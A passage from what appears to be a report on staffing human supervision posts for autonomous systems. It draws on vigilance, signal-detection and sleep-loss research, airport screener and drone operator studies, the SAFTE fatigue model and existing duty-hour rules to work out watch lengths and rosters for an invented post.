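Such jams can happen even when utilisation is low. Saephan and Sadler compared example runs with the same number of aircraft and found some of the longest queues in the least busy runs, where calls came in clumps separated by long quiet stretches. A manager should look at the busiest ten minutes as well as the hourly average. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many remote operators driverless cars would need if requests for help came in groups. For fleets the size of all the cars in Atlanta or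 Houston, the operators would be busy between 70% and 78% of the time. A post with five people would have much less spare capacity to absorb a burst.

Two-person approval is easier to plan for, but managers can easily forget to include it. If two people must each spend three minutes on every alert, the work doubles to the equivalent of 6 people working full time, and the post needs 9 on watch. If only one alert in ten needs a second person, 5 are still enough. The formula works as long as the manager counts each person's review separately.

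The average review time can mislead even more. An average of three minutes could mean that 57 of the 60 alerts take two minutes each and the other three take 22 minutes each. Those three take more than one supervisor's full time, and if two arrive together, two of the five supervisors are unavailable for 22 minutes. Such a mix also lengthens the queue. For a single reviewer at the same utilisation, the average wait would be about 50% longer than the simple formula predicts.

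The slow cases are probably also the ones that most need a human. A supervisor who knows the target is three minutes will feel pressure to stop at three, and the crew's log will list the target as met. It is better to let supervisors pass a difficult case to a colleague who is not taking new alerts, and to count that colleague as an extra person on watch.

Finally, tired people take longer over each check. If each check at the invented post takes five minutes instead of three, the 60 alerts occupy five people full time, and a crew of five starts to fall behind.

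## Setting how long one person may watch

The invented post was staffed on the assumption that its five supervisors work as well at the end of a watch as at the start. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s, and in the laboratory performance often declines within half an hour. In real jobs the decline is usually harder to find, so a manager shouldn't simply copy a limit from the laboratory.

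### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for faint blips. They were well trained and had strong reason to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a blank clock face with one pointer. The pointer moved 0.3 inches every second, but occasionally it moved 0.6 inches instead (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). People watched it for two hours, or about 7,200 movements, and had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

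Researchers have since found the same vigilance decrement in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. If performance at a post declines as it did in the clock test, a break every hour comes too late to prevent most of the decline.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decline by giving people a half-hour break, a telephone call or information about their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager's memo about concentration will probably do little to prevent missed alerts.

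### What makes the decline larger

A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and three colleagues pooled results from 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions. People became worse over time at telling signals from everything else, and the size of the decline depended heavily on the task. It was larger when events came quickly, when signals were faint, and when people had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. A display that shows a server's normal temperature beside its current one is therefore easier to watch than one that leaves the supervisor to remember what is normal.

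Irregular events are also harder to monitor because people have to watch continuously, whereas predictable intervals let them rest briefly between events. Training may help. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and then showed no decline.

The effect of watching several things at once is less clear. In one experiment with three displays, people got worse from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A manager who sees no decline should therefore also check that the crew performed well enough at the start.

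Some laboratory tasks resemble modern supervision more closely than the clock does. Researchers for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulation of a highly automated air traffic display for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft symbols, and people had to detect ten changes every half hour. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

### Different failures behind the same missed alerts

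A supervisor who catches fewer dangerous alerts late in a watch may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or may still tell them apart as well as ever but be more reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory distinguishes these failures using counts of both false alarms and catches.

The theory assumes that each alert looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor. Dangerous alerts look more suspicious on average, but some harmless ones look bad and some dangerous ones look fine. The supervisor raises the alarm when an alert passes some threshold of suspicion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average dangerous alert and the average harmless one. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and a higher c means more reluctance to raise the alarm. Both come from two percentages:

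d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of dangerous alerts the supervisor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones they wrongly report. The function z turns a percentage into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In the following invented example, a supervisor reviews 100 dangerous alerts and 1,000 harmless ones:

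| Supervisor's condition | Dangerous alerts caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84 | 67 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, more reluctant | 69 | 23 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Later, less able to tell alerts apart | 69 | 159 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, not looking 18% of the time | 69 | 55 | 2.1 | 0.55 |

The supervisor catches 69 dangerous alerts in each of the three later cases, so a manager cannot tell what went wrong from the catches alone, but can by also counting the false alarms.

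A supervisor who is reluctant to report doubtful cases may not need a rest. The manager could ask the supervisor to report them and stop complaining about false alarms, although the crew will then spend more time on harmless alerts. If a supervisor can no longer tell serious alerts from harmless ones, asking them to report more would only produce more false alarms. That supervisor needs a clearer display, a slower pace or a break.

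The supervisor in the last row judges alerts as well as before whenever they look at the screen, but the formulas make them seem both less sensitive and more reluctant, so the numbers need careful interpretation. Klein and Feltmate warn that looking away or daydreaming is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two failures.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that if a crew hardly ever raises a false alarm, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so growing reluctance to raise an alarm looks the same as falling sensitivity. Many supervision posts probably have this problem.

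### Why rare targets are easy to miss

The rarer a target is, the less willing people are to report it. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people caught a larger share of them and raised more false alarms. Over time, people became more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare, but they did not get worse at telling the rows apart.

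This reluctance is partly reasonable, because someone who has seen 5,000 harmless alerts in a row has good evidence that the next one is harmless too. But it is a problem if the organisation hired that person to catch the rare one that isn't. Airports deal with this by adding fake threats to screeners' X-ray images, which also lets them measure how many the screeners catch.

Training can also help. In several experiments described by the National Academies, people who had practised with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who had practised with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the tests. A realistic training session in which nothing happens for three hours may therefore be poor preparation for a quiet post.

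### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at watching. One group thinks that watching uses up limited mental resources that only rest restores. Grier (2003) notes that people who do it report a high mental workload on a standard NASA questionnaire, even though the task may look easy. This theory also explains why the decline is larger when events come faster.

Other researchers blame boredom. In the older version of this view, the task is too monotonous to keep people alert. In newer versions, people still have the capacity for attention but direct more and more of it to their own thoughts because the task is so unrewarding. If that is right, rewards or a more interesting task should help even without rest.

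Most of the decline may come from a shifting criterion, as people learn how rare the signals are and become more reluctant to report one. In 1979, Parasuraman proposed as a compromise that sensitivity falls only when the task loads memory and events come quickly, and that otherwise the criterion shifts.

Much of the recent evidence favours shifting criteria and lapses of attention over falling sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a 2026 experiment by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in criteria and lapses but none in sensitivity. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether each image in a stream appeared for a short or long time. Every image required an answer, so the researchers could see when people failed to respond. Within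 blocks of about five minutes, people detected fewer long images and raised fewer false alarms, while sensitivity did not measurably change. Failures to respond became more common but did not explain the shift in criterion.

Other new experiments did find falling sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), students saw a character for 40 milliseconds about once a second and had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Their sensitivity fell within nine minutes. The characters came faster than the images in Skinner and colleagues' experiment, which fits Parasuraman's view that pace matters. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains everything, which seems right.

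### What feedback can do

Robison and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out whether feedback reduces the decline. The students had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters. During the pause, half of them saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished, and the others saw only a countdown.

In the first experiment, with 595 students, sensitivity fell by 0.6 standard deviations from the first block to the last when students received no feedback, and hardly at all when they did. Part of the difference came from a jump in performance after students saw their first score. From the second block onward, the decline with feedback was about half as large as without it. In a second experiment, which had 99 students and lasted twice as long, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

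A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit. These students scored higher on reasoning tests. When the researchers combined data from the first and third experiments, feedback helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. They had not planned this analysis, so the difference in reasoning scores is a plausible explanation that still needs testing.

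The first two results are hard to explain with the theory that mental resources run out, because both groups had the same pauses and seeing a percentage on a screen is not rest. But the longest session was only 18 minutes, and nobody's job was at stake. Feedback is also harder to give at work, where the right answer may not be known for days, if ever, so a manager would need test cases with known answers. Feedback is worth trying, but I wouldn't lengthen anyone's watch because of it.

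### Airport screeners

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about real jobs from the decline seen in the laboratory. Wohleber (2019) describes a dispute about this between Peter Hancock and Joel Warm. Hancock attributes the decline to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control. Warm argued that automation turns real operators into passive monitors however good the display is. A drone study by Warm and his colleagues did find a decline.

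European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues that the limit was probably based on laboratory research into vigilance. Their 2023 paper, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, reports that it did not come from research on X-ray screening.

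*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) reports an earlier simulation in which screeners inspected images for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, but the screeners who took breaks reported less distress. Lower distress is still a reason to give breaks, particularly if the organisation wants people to stay in the job.

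The 2023 study tested the limit at a working airport for four months. It compared 22 screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes with 19 who kept to the usual 20 or so. All of them worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The two groups caught almost the same share of fake threats, 85.5% and 85.7%.

In the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady at low and average task loads but fell over time when the load was high. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think the screeners changed how they searched to save effort, which had little effect on their hit rate until the images came quickly.

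In an earlier airport study, Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern. When screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. They went from missing 6 threats in every 100 to missing 13. At slower rates, the hit rate was stable.

These results are good evidence that 20 minutes is not a natural limit of human attention, but weaker evidence for letting everyone work an hour. The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, partly because screeners could stop when they felt tired. An airport that forced them to continue might get worse results. The analysis also left out most night work, since it covered only sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m.

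The fifteen screeners who answered a questionnaire said, on average, that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 to 40 minutes if the results hold at other airports. They also found that differences between screeners explained over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, load, time of day and the date combined. Managers worried about missed threats may therefore gain more by identifying which screeners miss them than by shortening everyone's sessions.

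### When almost nothing happens

Screeners have a steady stream of bags to check, but a drone operator may watch the same house for hours. MIT News reported in 2012 that Predator shifts could last up to 12 hours.

In Hart's drone simulation at MIT, thirty people each supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours, three to a room. The required work took less than 2% of their time, but they found enough extra things to do to be busy for 11% of it. Video recordings showed that they gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time and divided their attention for 22%. They didn't watch it for the remaining 44%, when they read, used their phones, talked and sometimes slept. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

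People who paid more attention tended to perform better, and the top scorer gave the screen full attention for 75% of the session. But the runner-up scored only 1% lower, though he was distracted for almost a third of the time according to *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), or about 45% according to another paper from the same laboratory. He looked back at the screen just often enough to help when the automation required input.

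*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues), which gives the 45% figure, also tested whether chimes could teach other people to do the same. Nine students each worked two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. The chimes did not improve performance overall, and some students found them confusing because they were already paying attention. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them, but that is only one person. The group was distracted for just 12% of the time, so there were few bored people on whom to test the chimes.

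Whether a supervisor's attention can safely wander depends on the job. If a reliable alarm signals every event and the supervisor has a few minutes to respond, some reading or light paperwork may do little harm. If the supervisor is there to notice what the software misses, no alarm will alert them, so they need to watch continuously and therefore need shorter watches.

### A rule for watch length

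No formula can give the right watch length for a new post. In *Developing a Predictive Model for Vigilance Performance*, See, who led the 1995 meta-analysis, wrote that predicting how well people will keep watch was still a critical gap. A manager has to start with a cautious limit and test it.

I would start with 20-minute watches if decisions come every few seconds, if signals are faint or must be compared with something in memory, or if the supervisor is looking for what the software misses. For slower work with clear signals, 30 minutes is a reasonable start. Supervisors should be able to stop early without giving a reason.

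The manager can then choose the lowest acceptable hit rate and measure how long the crew stays above it at the busiest load the post must handle. The watch should end before the hit rate falls below that level. Measuring at an average load would hide the problem, since the screeners' decline appeared only when they were busy.

In Meuter and Lacherez's figures, airport screeners' hit rate is 92% at 20 minutes and 87% at 30 minutes. If the decline is steady, the rate falls to 90% after about 24 minutes, so a 20-minute watch is sensible at that load for an airport that requires 90%. If the airport requires 93%, even 20 minutes is too long, and it should slow the images down or try a shorter watch. The manager should also check false alarms, because a crew that has merely become reluctant to flag images may need different instructions instead of a shorter watch.

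Breaks mean that more people have to be present than are on watch:

people present = people on watch × (watch length + break length) ÷ watch length

The invented post needs 5 people on watch. With 20 minutes on and 10 minutes off, each person is on watch for two-thirds of the time, so the post needs 7.5 people, which rounds up to 8. Longer watches reduce the number less than one might expect:

| Minutes on watch | Minutes off | People present |
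|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 | 10 | 7 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 |

A 20-minute limit may well be stricter than this post needs. Each of the five supervisors investigates a new alert about every five minutes, which is very different from judging a bag every 11 seconds. But nobody has tested this crew yet, and a network failure could suddenly make the work much faster, so 8 people is a sensible start. If the hit rate holds up during busy periods, the company can raise the limit to 30 minutes and use one fewer person per shift, though raising it to 40 would not reduce the number further.

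Supervisors should spend the ten minutes off doing something different, such as stretching their legs or writing up a finished case. Clearing alerts from another queue does not count as a break. The drawback of very short watches is frequent changeovers, which may interrupt a case. With five seats and 20-minute watches, somebody leaves a seat every four minutes on average.

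## Setting duty hours and rest

Breaks do not make up for lost sleep, so the eight people on each shift at the invented post also need enough time off to sleep, and some of them have to work at night. Short sleep and night work do a lot of harm in laboratory studies, but night work did very little at a real airport. The reasons for this difference matter when writing a roster.

### Two weeks of short nights

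*Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) describes an experiment they published with colleagues in 2003. Healthy young adults lived in a laboratory and spent either four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights. Every two hours during the day, they took a ten-minute test that required them to respond as quickly as possible whenever a signal appeared. A response that took half a second or more counted as a lapse.

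People who had eight hours in bed hardly changed. The other two groups lapsed more often as the days went by, and their lapse rate had not levelled off after two weeks. By then, the people who had four hours in bed were doing almost as badly as people in another experiment did in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep.

The participants didn't feel that sleepy, though. Their ratings of sleepiness rose after the first short nights and then increased only a little, while their performance kept getting worse. The ratings did not reliably distinguish people sleeping six hours a night from those sleeping four. A supervisor who sincerely believes they have got used to six hours a night may therefore be wrong.

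Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone awake for 18 hours a day builds up just over two excess hours daily, or about 30 in two weeks.

Practice can hide the harm from short sleep. On an arithmetic test, people with eight hours in bed improved steadily over the two weeks, while those with four hours stayed about where they had started. Without the eight-hour group, the researchers might have concluded that short sleep was harmless. A company could make the same mistake with a crew learning new software, because flat results may mean that lack of sleep has cancelled out the expected improvement.

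### Slow recovery

In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, also from 2003, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues studied how quickly people recover. For seven nights, 66 people with commercial driving licences spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night. They then spent eight hours in bed each night for three nights.

The drivers with three hours in bed became slower every day. Those with five hours slowed down and then seemed to stabilise. Three eight-hour nights did not bring either group back to its starting speed. Drivers with seven hours in bed, who slept about 6.3 hours, seemed to slow down a little, but during the week of short nights they did not differ reliably from those with nine hours.

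The two experiments gave different results on whether performance keeps falling under moderate sleep loss or levels off. Slow recovery matters more for a roster. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, even ten hours in bed did not fully reverse the effects of five four-hour nights, so a single day off after a hard week is probably not enough.

A good night's sleep can also make people look more recovered than they are. In another experiment, people with a large sleep debt performed normally for the first few hours after a ten-hour sleep opportunity, then deteriorated much faster than rested people, especially at night. An alertness test at the start of a shift could easily miss this later decline.

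### Some people suffer much more than others

Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, kept 19 adults awake for 36 hours on several occasions. The same people did badly each time, and stable differences between people explained about two-thirds of the variation in lapses. A week of six-hour nights beforehand had a small effect by comparison.

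It is hard to predict who will cope with sleep loss. Performance when rested explained less than a quarter of the differences between people's performance without sleep, so the best supervisor on the day shift may be a poor choice for nights. People who stayed attentive without sleep did not necessarily do well on memory tests.

### Comparing tiredness with alcohol

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, compared the effects of staying awake with those of drinking, which gives managers an easier way to think about long days. They tested hand-eye coordination in people who stayed awake for 28 hours, and in the same people on another occasion as they drank alcohol. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries, and after 24 hours, about as badly as at 0.10%.

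Hours awake can't be converted reliably into an equivalent amount of alcohol. In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) criticised earlier studies of this kind for not dealing properly with practice effects and for their choice of statistics. The effects of time awake are also hard to separate from those of time of day, because people who wake in the morning reach 17 hours awake around midnight, when the body clock is already making them sleepy. Still, many organisations let a supervisor start a first night shift after 16 hours awake, though few would let one drink beforehand.

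### Which abilities fail first

The British Army tested more extreme sleep loss on 68 paratroopers, who defended positions on a cold, wet moor for up to nine days. Haslam, in *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations*, reports that one platoon had no scheduled sleep, one had an hour and a half a day and one had three hours a day. Everyone in the platoon with no scheduled sleep had dropped out after four nights, and military observers thought the platoon was no longer effective by the third day. In the platoon with three hours, 91% lasted all nine days.

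When the soldiers fired five rounds at a fixed card in their own time, their shots still landed as close together as before. They could also load a rifle about as quickly. But when they had to watch for targets that appeared for five seconds at unpredictable moments over 20 minutes, they hit fewer and fewer. They said afterwards that their eyes had wandered. Their scores on tests such as putting messages into code also dropped quickly over the first four days.

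The coding results probably exaggerate the effect of sleep loss alone. The soldiers took these tests between 2 and 7 a.m. during the sleepless period but in the daytime before and after it, and some of them had been asleep half an hour earlier. Morale also affected scores, which improved after a night in a warm, dry camp even though nobody got any extra sleep.

Supervising an autonomous system is much more like watching for targets than loading a rifle. Naitoh, of the Naval Health Research Center, warned that command staff may be especially vulnerable because they are often continuously busy and their most important tasks are very sensitive to sleep loss.

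Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, argued that many experiments underestimated the effects of sleep loss by giving people too little to do. They kept people busy in a simulated command post for 54 hours. In a companion experiment, Heslegrave and Angus (1985), in *The effects of task duration and work-session location on performance degradation*, had 12 students work through messages and tests for the same length of time. The students slowed down, giving fewer correct answers each minute after the first night and fewer again after the second, but the number of wrong answers barely changed. They also did better on tests just after a break than on tests in the middle of a work session, so an inspector who tests people just after a break will overestimate how well they perform during the session.

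Findings differ on whether sleep loss impairs reasoning. The students' logical reasoning slowed badly, but *Measuring the effects upon cognitive abilities of sleep loss during continuous operations* (1987) found no decline in logical thought. It did find worse visual scanning, more harmful lapses and more difficulty producing new responses. A tired supervisor may follow a familiar checklist well and still fail to notice an odd detail or think of what to do about it.

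Tired people also slow down in studies of real equipment and real workers. Fidock, Johnson and Stokes (2015), in *The Effect of Accumulated Sleep Loss on Usability*, tested 13 military participants on command software after one night without sleep and two nights of five hours' sleep. They became less efficient but completed their tasks just as effectively. In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, 17 controllers responded more slowly as their shifts went on, with more lapses at night, but missed few signals. Some were already impaired before their shift began.

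Tired people often work more slowly to stay accurate, which they cannot do if the machine sets the pace. The staffing formula for a post should therefore use the review time of a crew late in a run of night shifts.

### Four million bags

The best evidence from ordinary night work is far less alarming. Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 security officers at a European airport in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance* (2024), comparing shifts that began between midnight and 3 a.m., 3 and 6 a.m., and 6 and 8 a.m.

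The officers caught about 95% of the fake threats in the X-ray images, with no reliable difference between shifts. False alarms rose from a rate of about 14% by 0.31 percentage points on night shifts and 0.45 points on early morning shifts, or three to five more unnecessary searches per thousand bags. Decision times varied with the body clock, but mostly by a few tenths of a second, and the average decision took eight seconds.

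This conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it seems to, because the officers probably weren't very short of sleep. They were working at a bad hour, but most night shifts began at around 2 or 3 a.m., and the researchers assumed that officers had woken about two hours before starting rather than staying up since the previous morning. Shifts normally lasted eight hours. After three similar night or early shifts in a row, officers had to take 48 hours off, and the airport considered their preferences when it made the roster.

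The screeners also spent only about 20 minutes at a time on the X-ray screen before moving to another position. About one image in 50 contained a fake threat, so they regularly had something to find. People who cope badly with nights may have left the job or asked for other shifts. A drone operator who watches an empty road for ten hours has none of these advantages.

A 1998 US Army drone study suggests that the length of a duty period matters a lot at night. The study, described by Thompson and colleagues in the Air Force's 2006 report on shift work, compared flights of eight to ten hours with flights of three hours. On the long flights, crews at night were worse at detecting and recognising targets and reacted more slowly. The short flights showed no such change at night. Together with the airport data, this suggests that night supervision can work if people have slept and the work comes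 in short stretches, but it doesn't support a roster that relies on one crew until morning.

### The SAFTE model

Managers can estimate how tired a roster will make people before anyone has to work it. One of the best-known tools is SAFTE (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue, and Task Effectiveness), a model that the psychologist Steven Hursh developed for the US military. Its score is a percentage, with 100% roughly equal to the normal speed of a well-rested person on a reaction test:

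effectiveness = 100 × (reservoir ÷ 2,880) + body clock − grogginess

The reservoir represents stored sleep. It holds 2,880 units when full and loses half a unit for every minute awake, or 30 an hour, so it would be empty after four days without sleep. Sleep refills it at this rate per minute, up to a maximum of 3.4 units:

refill = 0.0026243 × units missing − 0.55 × c

An emptier reservoir fills faster. The body clock also affects the refill through c, which depends on the time of day, T, on the 24-hour clock:

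c = cos(2π(T − 18) ÷ 24) + 0.5 × cos(2π(T − 21) ÷ 12)

This value is highest at about 8 p.m. and lowest at about 4 a.m. An hour of sleep at night therefore restores more than an hour in the afternoon. The clock affects waking performance too:

body clock = (7 + 5 × share of reservoir missing) × c

A tired person's score varies more over the day than a rested person's. Grogginess lowers the score by up to five points right after waking and mostly fades within about 20 minutes.

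Suppose a supervisor at the invented post wakes at 7 a.m. with a full reservoir and starts a first night shift at 11 p.m. By 4 a.m., the supervisor has been awake for 21 hours and has used 630 units, leaving 2,250, or 78% of the total. The body clock lowers the figure by another 10.5 points, to 68%.

The supervisor goes home, sleeps from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. and returns for a second night:

| Time | First night | Second night |
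|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. | 87% | 82% |
| 4 a.m. | 68% | 62% |
| 7 a.m. | 69% | 64% |

Five hours of daytime sleep was not enough for the supervisor to recover from the first night. At 4 a.m. on the second night, the supervisor had been awake for only 14 hours, compared with 21 on the first, but the score was lower. A rule based only on hours since waking would rate the second night as safer.

These calculations leave out some factors, such as the gradual shift of the body clock in someone who works many nights in a row. Users of the model often treat 77% as similar to a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and 70% as similar to 0.08%, although those comparisons have the same weaknesses as Dawson and Reid's.

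SAFTE is useful for comparing rosters, but its score is little help in predicting what a particular supervisor will catch. A score of 68% doesn't mean someone will miss 32% of dangerous alerts. The airport officers caught about 95% of threats at hours when the body clock brings alertness near its lowest.

The model also describes an average person, and people differ greatly in how they respond to sleep loss. A roster does not show how someone actually slept or what happened during the shift. *Cognitive fatigue assessment in operational settings* (Jahanpour, Berberian and colleagues, 2020) points out that predictions based on rosters cannot account for bad weather, heavy traffic or other abnormal events. Two supervisors with the same sleep and the same shift would get the same score, even if one had a quiet night and the other spent three hours dealing with a network failure.

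### Rest rules in force

US airline pilots have the most detailed limits. They must have ten hours off before a duty period, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep, and 30 consecutive hours off every week. Duty limits also vary with the body clock. A normal two-pilot crew may be on duty for up to 14 hours if it starts in the morning and makes one or two flights, but for only 9 hours if it starts between midnight and 4 a.m.

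The FAA based these limits on sleep research after a crash near Buffalo in 2009 killed 50 people. It left out cargo airlines because of the cost, even though their pilots often fly at night. When something unexpected happens, the captain and the airline can agree to extend a duty period by up to two hours. The airline must report any extension of more than 30 minutes, so the FAA can count them, but public totals are hard to find.

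The US Air Force normally requires 12 hours off before flying, with time for eight hours of sleep. A pilot flying alone can usually be on duty for 12 hours and a basic transport crew for 16. The 12 hours off are more than the airline rule requires, but a commander can cut them to ten during continuous operations to keep crews on a 24-hour cycle. Crews then have less time to recover when fatigue is most likely to build up. More senior commanders can waive the limits altogether, and it is hard to find out how often they do.

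The Air Force also limits flying hours, for example to 56 a week. Thompson and colleagues concluded that such limits had significant shortcomings for shift workers. A cap on hours alone doesn't account for the time of day or how well the crew slept.

US air traffic controllers may work at most 10 hours in a row. In 2024, after a panel of sleep scientists reviewed their schedules, the FAA and the controllers' union agreed on 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift. A shortage of controllers can undermine these limits even when they are followed. Many controllers have had to work six-day weeks, which can meet the daily limits but leave only one day to recover, and even three nights of good sleep may not be enough.

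The US Navy changed its rules after two destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in 2017. The collisions killed 17 sailors, and investigators found that fatigue had contributed. Under the new policy for surface ships, sailors should be able to sleep for seven and a half hours a day, either all at once or as six hours and a nap. The Navy also encourages watches at the same time each day, so that sailors' body clocks can adjust.

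This is the most sensible of the four rules, because it concerns sleep itself and not just time off, but it may also be the one crews break most often. The Government Accountability Office surveyed surface warfare officers and estimated in 2021 that only 14% of them got at least seven hours of sleep a day, while 67% got five or less. Ships did not have enough sailors to do all the work and let everyone sleep, and a rest rule has little effect without enough people.

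Drone operators can borrow from these rules, but nobody knows how well the rules suit their work. *Summary Final Report for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in Air Carrier Operations* (Nesthus, Fercho and colleagues, 2021), a review for the FAA, found 99 relevant articles on duty time, shift work and fatigue. About half were reviews or guidelines, and very little of the research was about drone operators. The FAA had already given Wing, UPS and Amazon permission to deliver packages by drone, deciding case by case without a common standard for operator fatigue. Supervisors of AI agents have even less guidance than drone operators.

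### Naps, caffeine and prescribed stimulants

Naps should come before drugs, because they make up some of the lost sleep. In one experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, people stayed awake for 88 hours except for a two-hour nap every 12 hours. They had far fewer lapses than people who got no naps, though their performance still got slightly worse over the 88 hours.

A nap before the first night shift is especially useful. If the supervisor in the SAFTE example had slept from 2 to 4 p.m., the predicted score at 4 a.m. would have been about 71% instead of 68%. The gain is small, and a well-rested person may struggle to fall asleep in the afternoon, but the nap takes no time away from the shift.

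The people who napped were impaired when they woke, and this grogginess worsened as their sleep debt grew, especially at night. A supervisor who naps during a shift should therefore not go straight from bed to the console. Van Dongen and Dinges suggest that naps of around ten minutes may help without causing noticeable grogginess. After a longer nap, it is safer to allow at least 20 minutes before the next watch, and more for someone very short of sleep.

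Caffeine works quickly and can remove some of that grogginess. About half of a dose is still in the body after five hours, so coffee at 4 a.m. can spoil the sleep that a night worker needs at 9. Caffeine is reasonable for one bad night but not for a month of them, because it becomes less useful as sleep debt grows. In a 2017 experiment by US Army researchers, people spent five hours in bed for five nights and took 200 milligrams of caffeine, about two cups of coffee, twice a day. They did better than people on a placebo at first, but the benefit was gone after three nights.

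Military doctors sometimes prescribe stronger stimulants. US Air Force crews have used dextroamphetamine and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. Army researchers compared both with a large, 600-milligram dose of caffeine in people who had been awake for more than 60 hours. All three drugs improved reaction speed by similar amounts. The prescription drugs stay in the body longer than caffeine, which helps on a long flight but makes it harder to sleep afterwards.

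Stimulants can keep tired supervisors awake without restoring their judgement. In a study by Army researchers, sleep-deprived people who took repeated doses of caffeine still made poor choices in a gambling game that rewards learning from losses. Canadian military researchers found that modafinil made sleep-deprived people overconfident about their own answers. That is a bad side effect for a supervisor, who has to notice when something is wrong, including their own mistakes.

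Stimulants make sense for a pilot who has to land an aircraft and cannot hand over to anyone else, but a supervisor on the ground usually can hand over. A post where supervisors regularly need prescription drugs to stay awake overnight should have more staff.

### Hours for the invented post

The airport's roster is the best to copy because its night workers kept catching threats. The invented post should start with eight-hour shifts, no more than three nights in a row and at least 48 hours off afterwards. Supervisors should have 12 hours off between shifts, which leaves time to travel, eat and still sleep for about eight hours.

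The company should also ask people when they last woke up, and take anyone who has been awake for 17 hours off watch. On the first night, a supervisor who got up at 7 a.m. will reach that limit at midnight, one hour into the shift. The company can start the night shift later, or ask people to sleep in the afternoon and give them no other duties that day. For later nights, it should also ask about total sleep, since the supervisor in the example scored worst on a night when they would not have reached 17 hours awake until the shift ended.

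Keeping eight people on duty around the clock takes 1,344 hours of work a week. With a 40-hour week, the company needs 34 people before it allows for holidays and illness. If it hires 25 and fills the gaps with overtime, each person will have to work almost 54 hours a week, and the time will come out of their sleep or their days off.

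## Rotating crews and handing over control

A roster can keep every shift within the length limits and still wear crews out if there are too few staff to fill it. This happened to a US Air Force squadron that flew Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Researchers tested its crews in 2005, the squadron changed its schedule, and a 2006 survey assessed whether the change had helped.

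### The Predator crews at Nellis

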